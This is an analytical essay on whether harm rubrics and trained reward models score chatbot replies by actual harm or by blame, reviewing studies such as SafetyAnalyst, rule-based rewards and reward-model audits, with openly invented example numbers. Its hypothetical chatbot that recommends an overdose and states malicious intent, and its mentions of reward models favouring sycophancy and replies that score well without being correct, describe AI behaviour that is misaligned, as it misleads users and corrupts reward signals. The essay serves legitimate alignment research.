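Suppose a chatbot sneers at the parent who asked about the painkiller, then recommends twice the correct dose. The experimenter tells raters that a mildly rude reply would lose 1 point, and that the scale has no upper limit. Asked how bad the reply is, one rater takes off 12 points. The same rater might fill in the rubric like this (all the numbers are invented):

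| Who | Harm | Severity | Probability | Reversibility | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Humiliation | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Child | Treatable poisoning | 36 | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Child | Lasting liver damage | 200 | 0.05% | 2 | 0.2 |

The rater also thinks that the parent may stop asking the chatbot for useful advice, and puts that lost benefit at 0.5. The answers combine into

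$$P = \sum_i S_i q_i r_i + L = 1.0 + 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.5$$

where $S_i$ is the severity of each harm, $q_i$ its probability, $r_i$ a multiplier that is higher for lasting harm, and $L$ the lost benefit. This approximates the consequence-tracking baseline. The other 8.5 points of the condemnation score could be retribution, although they could also reflect worry about the model's future replies or a harm that the form left out.

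A computer should calculate the total, because a rater who sees it can adjust the estimates until they produce the penalty the rater wanted. The rubric can also catch honest mistakes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. A question about who is affected might have made the annotators think of those users.

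### How SafetyAnalyst adds up harms and benefits

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, automated a similar analysis to decide which requests a chatbot should not answer. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model assumes that the chatbot answers the request helpfully, and lists everyone the answer might affect.
2. For each of them, it lists actions that could do harm or good, and the effects of each action.
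3. It labels each effect as immediate or later, as low, medium or high in likelihood, and on a four-level scale of severity. Reversibility is part of severity, so "minor" harms are reversible and "major" ones are not.
4. A formula adds up the effects, with benefits counting against harms.

The harmfulness score is

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_{\text{people}} \sum_{\text{actions}} \sum_{\text{effects}} \gamma \, W_{\text{action}} W_{\text{likelihood}} W_{\text{severity}} W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

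where each $W$ is a weight and $\gamma$ discounts benefits and later effects. There are 28 adjustable numbers in all, 16 of them for kinds of harmful action, such as defamation or privacy violations. Li and colleagues fitted them to 500 requests that already had a label of harmful or benign.

The fitted weights would be a poor way to set proportionate penalties. "Low" likelihood means anything below 30%, and its weight was close to zero, so a 5% chance of poisoning a child would barely count. All severity levels above "minor" got about the same weight, so a death would count about as much as a treatable injury.

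An ablation test, which scrambles one kind of information to see how much the system depends on it, confirms that severity made little difference. Li and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system catches more harmful requests with fewer false alarms. On one set of requests, shuffling the severity labels changed F1 from 88.8 to 89.1, while shuffling the likelihood labels cut it to 76.6. A likely explanation is that the system only had to sort requests into harmful and benign, so a request that would injure someone belonged in the same category as one that would kill them.

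The total also depends on how many effects the language model lists. For harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 22 affected parties on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro fewer than 11. With the same weights, the model that lists more could give the same request a much higher score.

On public benchmarks, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best of the specialised systems Li and colleagues tested it against. But WildGuard was better on four of the six tests, and SafetyAnalyst's lead came mostly from one test that supplied over half the requests. GPT-4 scored 81.6 without building a list of harms, so the main advantage of SafetyAnalyst's list is that people can inspect it.

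F1 is also the wrong measure of whether the system estimates harm well. The benchmark labels are themselves overall verdicts on whether a request is harmful, so a high score means that SafetyAnalyst reproduces those verdicts. For evidence about the estimates, Li and colleagues asked 40 people to check the lists that SafetyAnalyst produced:

| Judgment by the people checking | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
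| The effect is plausible | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| The severity or extent is reasonable | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| The likelihood is reasonable | 73.4% | 65.9% |
| The timing is reasonable | 76.5% | 74.2% |

Li and colleagues describe this as broad agreement, which seems too strong because people found almost half of the listed harms implausible. The percentages also leave out anyone who was unsure.

### Scoring rules instead of harms

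Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards, an earlier method from OpenAI, also break a judgment into parts, but the parts are rules. The developers first write a policy about which requests the model should refuse and in what style. They turn it into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and training uses the total

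$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. The developers choose the weights $w_i$ by fitting them to example replies that the policy has already ranked.

This kind of score measures compliance with the scoring rules rather than harm. Mu and colleagues give one simplified instruction for scoring responses to a request the model should refuse. A brief apology and refusal gets 7, each undesirable quality lowers the score by a point, and any disallowed content gets the lowest score, 1. Instructions for stealing a bicycle or building a bomb would both get 1, and a judgmental refusal would lose a point even if it hurt nobody.

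The largest grading model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly. The researchers had tuned the grading prompts on the same 518 replies, so accuracy on new replies could be lower. The trained model scored 97.1 on a version of F1 that balances safety against usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. These results are good evidence that precise rules can reduce unnecessary refusals, but not that the penalties matched the harm.

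Rubrics from 2025 and 2026 vary in the same way. The grading scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* measures harm, the *SciHazard* formula partly measures it, and the *Safe RLHF-V* guidelines measure compliance with a preferred style. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measures agreement with earlier preferences, whatever motive was behind them. An AI judge that checks a list of criteria could be measuring any of these, depending on the criteria. A developer can test whether the judge's score tracks harm by making a reply more dangerous without breaking any further rule and seeing whether the score falls.

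### Blame makes harm look bigger

Limiting a rubric to harm assumes that people can estimate harm without being influenced by blame. Ames and Fiske (2013) tested this assumption in five studies with 675 people, reported in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*.

In the first experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others read that he had lost the money on purpose so that employees would work harder. According to Scientific American Mind's *A “Blame Bias” Distorts Our Judgment*, people rated the harm to employees 39% higher when he had intended it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases* explains that the employees in both versions knew nothing about the investment or the motive, so a feeling of betrayal could not have added to the harm.

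In another study, people had to add up the cost of harm instead of giving an opinion about it. They read that a river had dried up and ruined farmers' crops, either because of a drought or because a landowner had diverted the water to hurt the farmers. They then saw seven costs in quick succession and had to give the total, which was $2,862. Those who read about the drought gave an average of $2,753, and those who read about the landowner gave an average of about $5,100.

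According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, the bias remained when people could earn money for accuracy. It also remained when they had one space for the total damage and another for punitive damages, so having nowhere else to express their anger can't be the only reason they inflated the harm. Adding a separate rubric question, such as "How much does the model deserve to be marked down?", might therefore not remove the bias from raters' harm estimates.

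Unlike the landowner's actions, the drought involved neither bad intent nor a human cause, so intent alone may not explain the size of the gap. Scientific American describes the comparison as an accidental diversion, which would be a better test of intent. The executive experiment avoids this problem because a person caused the loss in both versions. The addition task is also unusual because people had to remember numbers that flashed past. A rater who can reread a reply may make smaller errors.

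Ames and Fiske report that the motivation to blame fully explained the effect statistically. This analysis can't prove that the motivation caused the effect, because the experimenter doesn't assign motivation at random. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they measured the motivation more directly and found that people who had read about an intended harm chose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks.

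If raters respond to a malicious reasoning trace as people responded to the landowner, they might estimate the expected harm to the child at 3.7 instead of 2.0. A rater who then deducts 3.7 points is trying to track consequences and, by their own estimate, succeeding. The rubric would have changed the rater's aim, but blame would still affect the score by raising the harm estimate.

Multiplication could make this worse. A rater who overstates severity, probability and irreversibility by only 20% each will overstate the expected harm by

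$$1.2 \times 1.2 \times 1.2 - 1 \approx 73\%$$

The same bias affects experiments that compare penalties with raters' own harm estimates. Inflated estimates make retributive penalties look justified by harm, so the experimenter will underestimate how retributive the penalties are.

### Blame also changes what people call the cause

When raters estimate how likely a reply is to lead to harm, they are partly judging cause. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, asked 174 students about a driver who hit another car while speeding home to hide either his parents' anniversary present or a vial of cocaine. Oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign also contributed to the crash.

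The students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". John's speed and the crash were the same in both versions, but 69 of the 87 students who read about the cocaine named him, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present.

The effect looks huge partly because students could name only one cause. When they rated how far John was the cause, from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.50 and 5.70. Some may also have suspected that a driver with cocaine at home had taken some, which would be a reasonable inference about the crash. Alicke reports no effect of the motive on how much money students thought the injured driver should get. The averages were about $22,900 and $20,600, a small gap given how widely the awards varied. So blame doesn't necessarily change every answer about an event, though John, unlike the landowner, never meant to hurt anyone.

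Alicke had 290 other students read about Robert, who missed a concert after four mishaps that each delayed him equally. One was his own fault, such as a speeding ticket. When asked how things could have gone differently, the students tended to pick the mishap that was his fault.

Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, call this process "blame validation", in which people first blame someone and then adjust their standards of evidence to fit. Gilbert describes experiments that support a less emotional explanation. People gave a character a larger causal role merely for having knowledge, apparently because they could more easily imagine her preventing the outcome. If this is right, a rater could overstate a malicious model's influence without being angry at it. Under either explanation, the estimate would depend on the model's state of mind as well as on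 what its reply would do.

### Keeping blame out of the estimates

The simplest remedy is to hide the cues to intent. People who attributed the loss to the drought were off by only about $100, so estimates can be quite accurate when there is nobody to blame. An experimenter could delete the reasoning trace before anyone estimates harm, but an insult that the parent would read has to stay because it causes some of the harm.

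Whether raters know about a model's bad record may matter less. In *Moral contamination*, people judged someone who broke a child's arm much more harshly if the act was intentional, but how bad the person had been before made no significant difference. However, people were rating immorality and blame, and estimates of harm might follow a different pattern.

A second remedy is to split the questions among raters. The person who estimates severity could read only that a 10 kg child has swallowed twice the correct dose of a painkiller, without seeing the chatbot's reply. Someone else could estimate how many parents in 100 would give that dose after reading the reply, and how many would give it after reading a correct one. The difference between these two estimates measures the reply's effect, so no one has to judge what "caused" the overdose. Splitting the questions this way is more promising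 than giving one person separate boxes, which failed in Ames and Fiske's study, but that study didn't test the split.

Anchoring the scale with known cases should help with the kind of erratic numbers that Kahneman and colleagues found in dollar awards. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions* reports that jurors seem to benefit from help turning their sense of an injury into a number. But anchors can mislead. In *Time is Money*, an experiment with 732 people who watched a realistic trial on video, large lump-sum demands led to larger verdicts. Experimenters should therefore take reference cases from medical data and include both mild and severe ones. Anchors will make raters' numbers more comparable, but an angry rater can still place a malicious reply too high on a well-anchored scale.

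The last remedy is to check the estimates against outside data. Suppose hospital records imply that 2 in 100 children who receive a double dose need treatment. Raters estimate 3 in 100 when the double dose is described as an innocent mistake by the model, and 6 in 100 when it is described as intended to make the child ill. Ignorance of the true rate could explain why both estimates are too high, but not why one is double the other. The experimenter can replace both with 2 in 100. No such records exist for humiliation, so this works best for physical and financial harm.

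An experimenter could measure how much a rubric helps by using a polite reply that recommends a double dose, with either a benign or a malicious trace. Everyone would see the same safety record for the model, and would know that a mildly rude reply loses 1 point. The invented averages below assume that the overdose has an expected harm of 2:

| Method | Benign trace | Malicious trace | Difference |
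|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation score | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Harm rubric, trace visible | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Harm rubric, trace hidden | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Malice adds 4.0 points to the condemnation score but 1.5 points to the rubric score when raters can see the trace. When the trace is hidden, malice adds nothing, because the two replies are identical. The percentage increases with the trace visible are closer, at 80% for the condemnation score and 68% for the rubric score. Multiplying all the rubric scores to fill the old scale would therefore bring back much of the effect.

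### Wrongs that a harm rubric misses

One objection to harm rubrics is that they can remove more than the retributive part of a score. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that a pharmacist has checked its advice. No pharmacist has, but the dose is correct and the parent never finds out. The rubric gives this lie a penalty of about zero, yet a rater could mark it down without being retributive, as with the chatbot that reads out a private diary. Disrespect that the user never sees raises the same problem.

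Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) cite anthropological research suggesting that moral judgment covers justice as well as people's duties to their group, their relationships and their God. A form about injuries and probabilities gives raters who care about such things no way to record those concerns.

A defender of the rubric could plausibly reply that lies do harm in the long run by making people trust chatbots less. But the harm from one undiscovered lie is so hard to estimate that raters would probably choose a number to match their disapproval. It seems better for the developer to give deceit its own line with a fixed penalty, say 3 points, before anyone sees the replies. A rater's anger at a particular reply then can't change the amount. The developer still has to decide how many points a lie is worth, and data about injuries can't settle that.

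The weights on ordinary harms are also moral choices, such as the example rubric's doubled penalty for lasting damage. In SafetyAnalyst, a benefit counts for 7.59% as much as a comparable harm, and defamation has a higher weight than harm to children. Li and colleagues say that the weights reflect the values of whoever labelled the training requests. They also accept that adding up harms and benefits isn't enough for safe decisions, and that actions may matter apart from their effects.

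If the labellers condemned some kinds of request out of indignation, the fitted weights could reflect that indignation, even though the system includes no question about what anyone deserves. But the weights are visible, so someone who thinks defamation counts for too much can lower one number and see which verdicts change, which they can't do with a condemnation score.

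## Does a trained reward model carry a retributive weighting?

No published study seems to have tested whether a trained reward model penalises contempt more heavily than its harm justifies. The test would be fairly easy, because a researcher can score thousands of replies without recruiting anyone. The researcher would score controlled pairs of replies and compare the differences in reward with the consequence-tracking baseline. Because a reward model has no motives, the test can only reveal a pattern that retributive ratings might have left behind.

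### Changing harm, tone or intent

The researcher could start with a polite reply that gives the parent the correct dose, 5 ml, and then change one thing about it at a time. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What changes | Edit | Baseline penalty | Fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "5 ml" becomes "50 ml" | 10 | 0.5 |
| Tone | The opening sentence becomes contemptuous | 1 | 1.5 |
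| Stated intent | The reasoning trace says that the model wants the child to get ill | 0 | 0.8 |

The researcher should compare ratios, because reward points aren't units of harm. On the baseline, the penalty for the dangerous error should be ten times the penalty for contempt. In the rewards, the penalty for contempt is three times the penalty for the error, so contempt's relative weight is 30 times too high. If the two effects add up, the rude reply with the correct dose scores 1.0 lower than the polite overdose, and the reward model predicts that about 73% of raters would choose the overdose. The researcher should also score that pair directly, since the effects may not add up.

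The tone pair separates the two motives less cleanly for a reward model than for people. Experimenters can tell human raters that a filter deleted the sneer before the parent saw it, but there is little reason to expect a reward model's score to reflect such a note. The baseline therefore has to include the harm of the insult. The intent pair makes sense only for a reward model trained on reasoning traces, because a model's score for an unfamiliar kind of text may mean very little.

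The penalty for the overdose could also be small because the reward model lacks medical knowledge. To check this, the researcher could add the correct dose to the parent's question, for example "The label recommends 5 ml for a 10 kg child." If the penalty for "50 ml" then rose from 0.5 to 4, the reward model probably lacked the information to detect the error.

A single pair might give an odd result because of one word. With 200 questions and differently worded sneers, the average penalty would be much more reliable. If the penalties had a standard deviation of 1 point across questions, each average would have a standard error of about 0.07.

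### Why only differences within one prompt count

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Training on choices therefore can't detect a constant added to the reward of every reply to a prompt, and this constant could differ between prompts. If a sneering reply about painkillers scores -3 and a dangerous reply about wiring scores -1, we can't conclude that the reward model penalises sneering more, because the painkiller question might have a lower constant. To compare the two penalties, the researcher needs to subtract each score from that of an acceptable reply to the same question.

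Penalties from different reward models are harder to compare because the models score on different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token (a word or fragment of text) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The average score ranged from about -30 to 17 across the models, and the standard deviation ranged from less than a thirtieth of a point to more than three points. A researcher who audits several reward models should therefore compare them by the ratio of the contempt penalty to the error penalty.

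The same study suggests that reward models may distinguish poorly between bad replies. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. The models' rankings also had only a modest average rank correlation (0.29) with those of visitors to a website that compares things, people and concepts. Agreement was weaker for the 100 items people ranked lowest (0.08) than for the 100 they ranked highest (0.19). Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which reply is better, instead of which is worse, may contribute to this. If so, advice that leads to a mild overdose and advice that leads to a lethal one could get similar rewards even though no rater thought them equally bad. But these results may not apply to medical advice, because they come from very short answers and asking for the "worst thing ever" tended to reverse the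 pattern for positive and negative words.

### What audits have found so far

One way to audit a reward model is to regress its scores on features of existing replies, as policy capturing does with a rater's scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this with HH-RLHF in *SEAL*. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts for 19 features and gave each prompt its own constant in the regression. They compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained without HH-RLHF and one with it.

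Without training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with the same other features. With it, the model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher, and the extra reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This is good evidence that people's choices can teach a reward model to penalise harm. However, GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text only as harmless or not, so an insult and a poisoning might both count as harmful, and we can't tell from the 2.09-point difference whether the penalty grows with the harm. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

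Rewriting the same reply isolates a feature better than regression does, but language models often change more than they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the first letter, but it also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from -7.6 to -5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of removing the vowel.

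They solve this by rewriting the review a second time to restore the vowel, then comparing the two rewrites. Both now have clean spelling, and in this example both score -5.6, so the vowel has no effect. Across the experiment, the double rewrite gave an effect close to the expected zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single rewrite became more misleading as they added more. On real reward models, the method gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short replies did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement.

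Double rewriting is proven to cancel out unwanted changes only if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the reward separately from the feature under study. The first condition is doubtful for contempt. A language model may add reassurance and qualifications when it makes a reply politer and remove them when it makes the reply rude again, and these changes wouldn't cancel out.

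*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a control reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred reply was the politer one. The politer replies were 29% longer and contained 37% more hedges, such as "perhaps". The politer reply had an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, and the other reply never had one. The control model still scored the harmful reply higher in 9.5% of test pairs, possibly because the harmful replies contained more hedges. For an audit of contempt, it therefore seems safer to write the sneers by hand and match them to neutral sentences of the same length.

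Revel and colleagues tested tone more directly by having a small language model rewrite about 1% of the HH-RLHF pairs in a different style. The reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones. Among the features they tracked, only changes in how positive a reply sounded had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model would stop agreeing with people rose by 13% when the preferred reply became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive. (The paper's text uses "chosen" for both results, but its notation shows that the second is for rejected replies.) These effects are small, and making a reply slightly less positive is very different from insulting a parent.

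More recent audits mostly test for other faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. They also found that rewards depended on answer order and on whether a reply was written in the style of a particular model. *DynaCF* (2026) does measure tone. It neutralises features such as tone and formatting in the preferred reply and calculates how much that reply's lead over the rejected one changes. But it records only the size of the change, so a reward model that penalised sneers and one that rewarded them could get the same sensitivity score. An audit for retribution would also need to record the direction of the change.

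Reading some low-scoring replies and guessing what they have in common would also be a mistake. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why one reply scored higher than another, then tested each explanation with two edits. If the explanation is right, adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring reply should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower its reward. Only 48% of the explanations from the most successful version passed both tests, though clumsy edits may account for some of the failures. An audit of contempt should also use both edits, adding sneers to neutral replies and removing them from contemptuous ones, because Reber and colleagues found that the effect of adding a feature can differ substantially from the effect of removing it.

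### Where did the weighting come from?

Suppose the audit confirms that contempt costs 1.5 points and the dangerous error only 0.5. The researcher could trace the cause by asking the original raters to judge the same pairs, and by training two more reward models. One would learn from numerical harm estimates for the same replies. The other would learn from the original ratings, but start from a different pretrained language model. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

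| Source of the penalties | Contempt | Tenfold dose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Raters' choices on the same pairs | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Reward model trained on harm estimates | 1.2 | 8.0 | 0.15 |
| Same ratings, different pretrained model | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The second row gives the reward gaps that fit the raters' choices if 80% prefer the neutral reply to the contemptuous one and 62% prefer the correct dose.

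In this example, the ratings are the most likely source of the reward model's weighting. The model closely reproduces the raters' choices, and changing the pretrained model makes little difference. Training on harm estimates nearly restores the right ratio, so the original model's weighting wasn't due to an inability to recognise a dangerous dose.

#### Comparing the reward model with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used double rewriting to make pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because three people are a small panel for replies that differ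 so little.

People slightly disliked the added features (the average correlation with their choices was -0.12), whereas a strong reward model tended to score them higher (0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. Raters had preferred the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one reply used it, and the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models can greatly amplify weak tendencies in the training data.

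If so, a reward model could penalise contempt heavily even though few raters punished it. In the second row of the table, the raters' own penalty for contempt would then be much smaller than 1.5. Changing the training data can help confirm the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the rejected reply had the unwanted feature, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original model already gave sycophantic replies the higher score less often than people preferred them.

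A reward model can also fail to learn its raters' choices. In Revel and colleagues' study, the reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored the reply raters had rejected higher in 26% of pairs. If only a few raters punish insults, the reward model may treat their choices as noise. Proportionate scores from a reward model are therefore only weak evidence that its raters weren't retributive.

#### The pretrained model underneath

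Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a pretrained language model, whose tendencies can survive this further training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For the "greatest thing ever" question, the Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". They found the same difference in the probabilities the original language models gave these words.

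The difference shrank early in training, but in some experiments it never disappeared. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 preference pairs. Two other reward models still showed a striking difference after more than 630,000 pairs, although their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

A pretrained model that gives more weight to relationships might produce a reward model that penalises rudeness more, but nobody seems to have tested this. The fourth row of the table describes a test in which the researcher changes only the pretrained model. If the ratio of the penalties then fell from 3.0 to 0.5, the raters could not explain the whole pattern. Comparing the probabilities that the two pretrained models give to the neutral and contemptuous replies would help to show whether the difference was already present before reward training.

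### Why the raters may still not be retributive

Even if the weighting is traced to the ratings, contempt could get the larger penalty only because more raters notice a sneer than a wrong dose, as with the spelling mistake and the overdose. The researcher can test this by showing raters the correct dose. If 95% then reject the overdose, its gap rises from 0.5 to 2.9, about twice the gap for contempt. That is still far from ten to one, but raters' choices are a poor measure of how bad they think a reply is. Finding out whether retribution explains any of the remaining weight on contempt would require further experiments on the raters themselves, such as one that gives both models the same safety record.

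The reward model might also have learned to penalise certain words instead of contempt. Christian and colleagues' 2025 study found very low scores for some words that refer to minority groups, such as "homosexuals", even as answers to a harmless question. The researchers suggest that such words may appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected training examples. The same could be true of insulting words. An audit should therefore include a kind reply that uses one, such as "You're not an idiot for asking." If this reply loses almost as much reward as the sneer does, the penalty is mostly for the word.

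### Would the trained model show the same skew?

A skewed reward need not produce an equally skewed language model. In theory, training changes the relative probability of two replies according to

$$\frac{\pi_r(A \mid x)}{\pi_r(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B \mid x)} \times e^{\beta\,(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the language model before this training, $\pi_r$ is the model afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training follows the reward. The result depends on what the model was already likely to write as well as on the reward.

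Suppose that in every 1,000 replies the model sneers once and makes 50 dangerous errors, and that $\beta$ is 1. The table compares the skewed penalties with penalties in the right proportion:

| Penalty for contempt | Penalty for error | Sneers left | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 31 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 12 |

Compared with the proportionate reward, the skewed reward leaves 19 more dangerous errors in every 1,000 replies and prevents less than one extra sneer. But the model rarely sneered to begin with, so even the skewed reward prevents far more errors than sneers. A developer who looked only at the trained model's behaviour might therefore think the reward mainly discourages errors.

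Real training only approximates this formula, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the model trained on it. There is some reason to expect an effect. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), reward models that favour length or confidence can lead language models to write replies that score higher without being more correct. The paper proposes editing only the reward head, the last part of the reward model, which calculates the score. Across five reward models, this improved average results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

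A similar edit could test whether the weighting on contempt affects a language model trained on the rewards. The researcher would reduce the contempt penalty from 1.5 to 0.05, a tenth of the error penalty, and check that the other penalties stayed the same. They would then train one copy of a language model on the original rewards and another on the edited ones. Comparing the number of sneers and dangerous errors in the two copies' replies to new questions would measure how much of the skew had carried over from the rewards to the language model.
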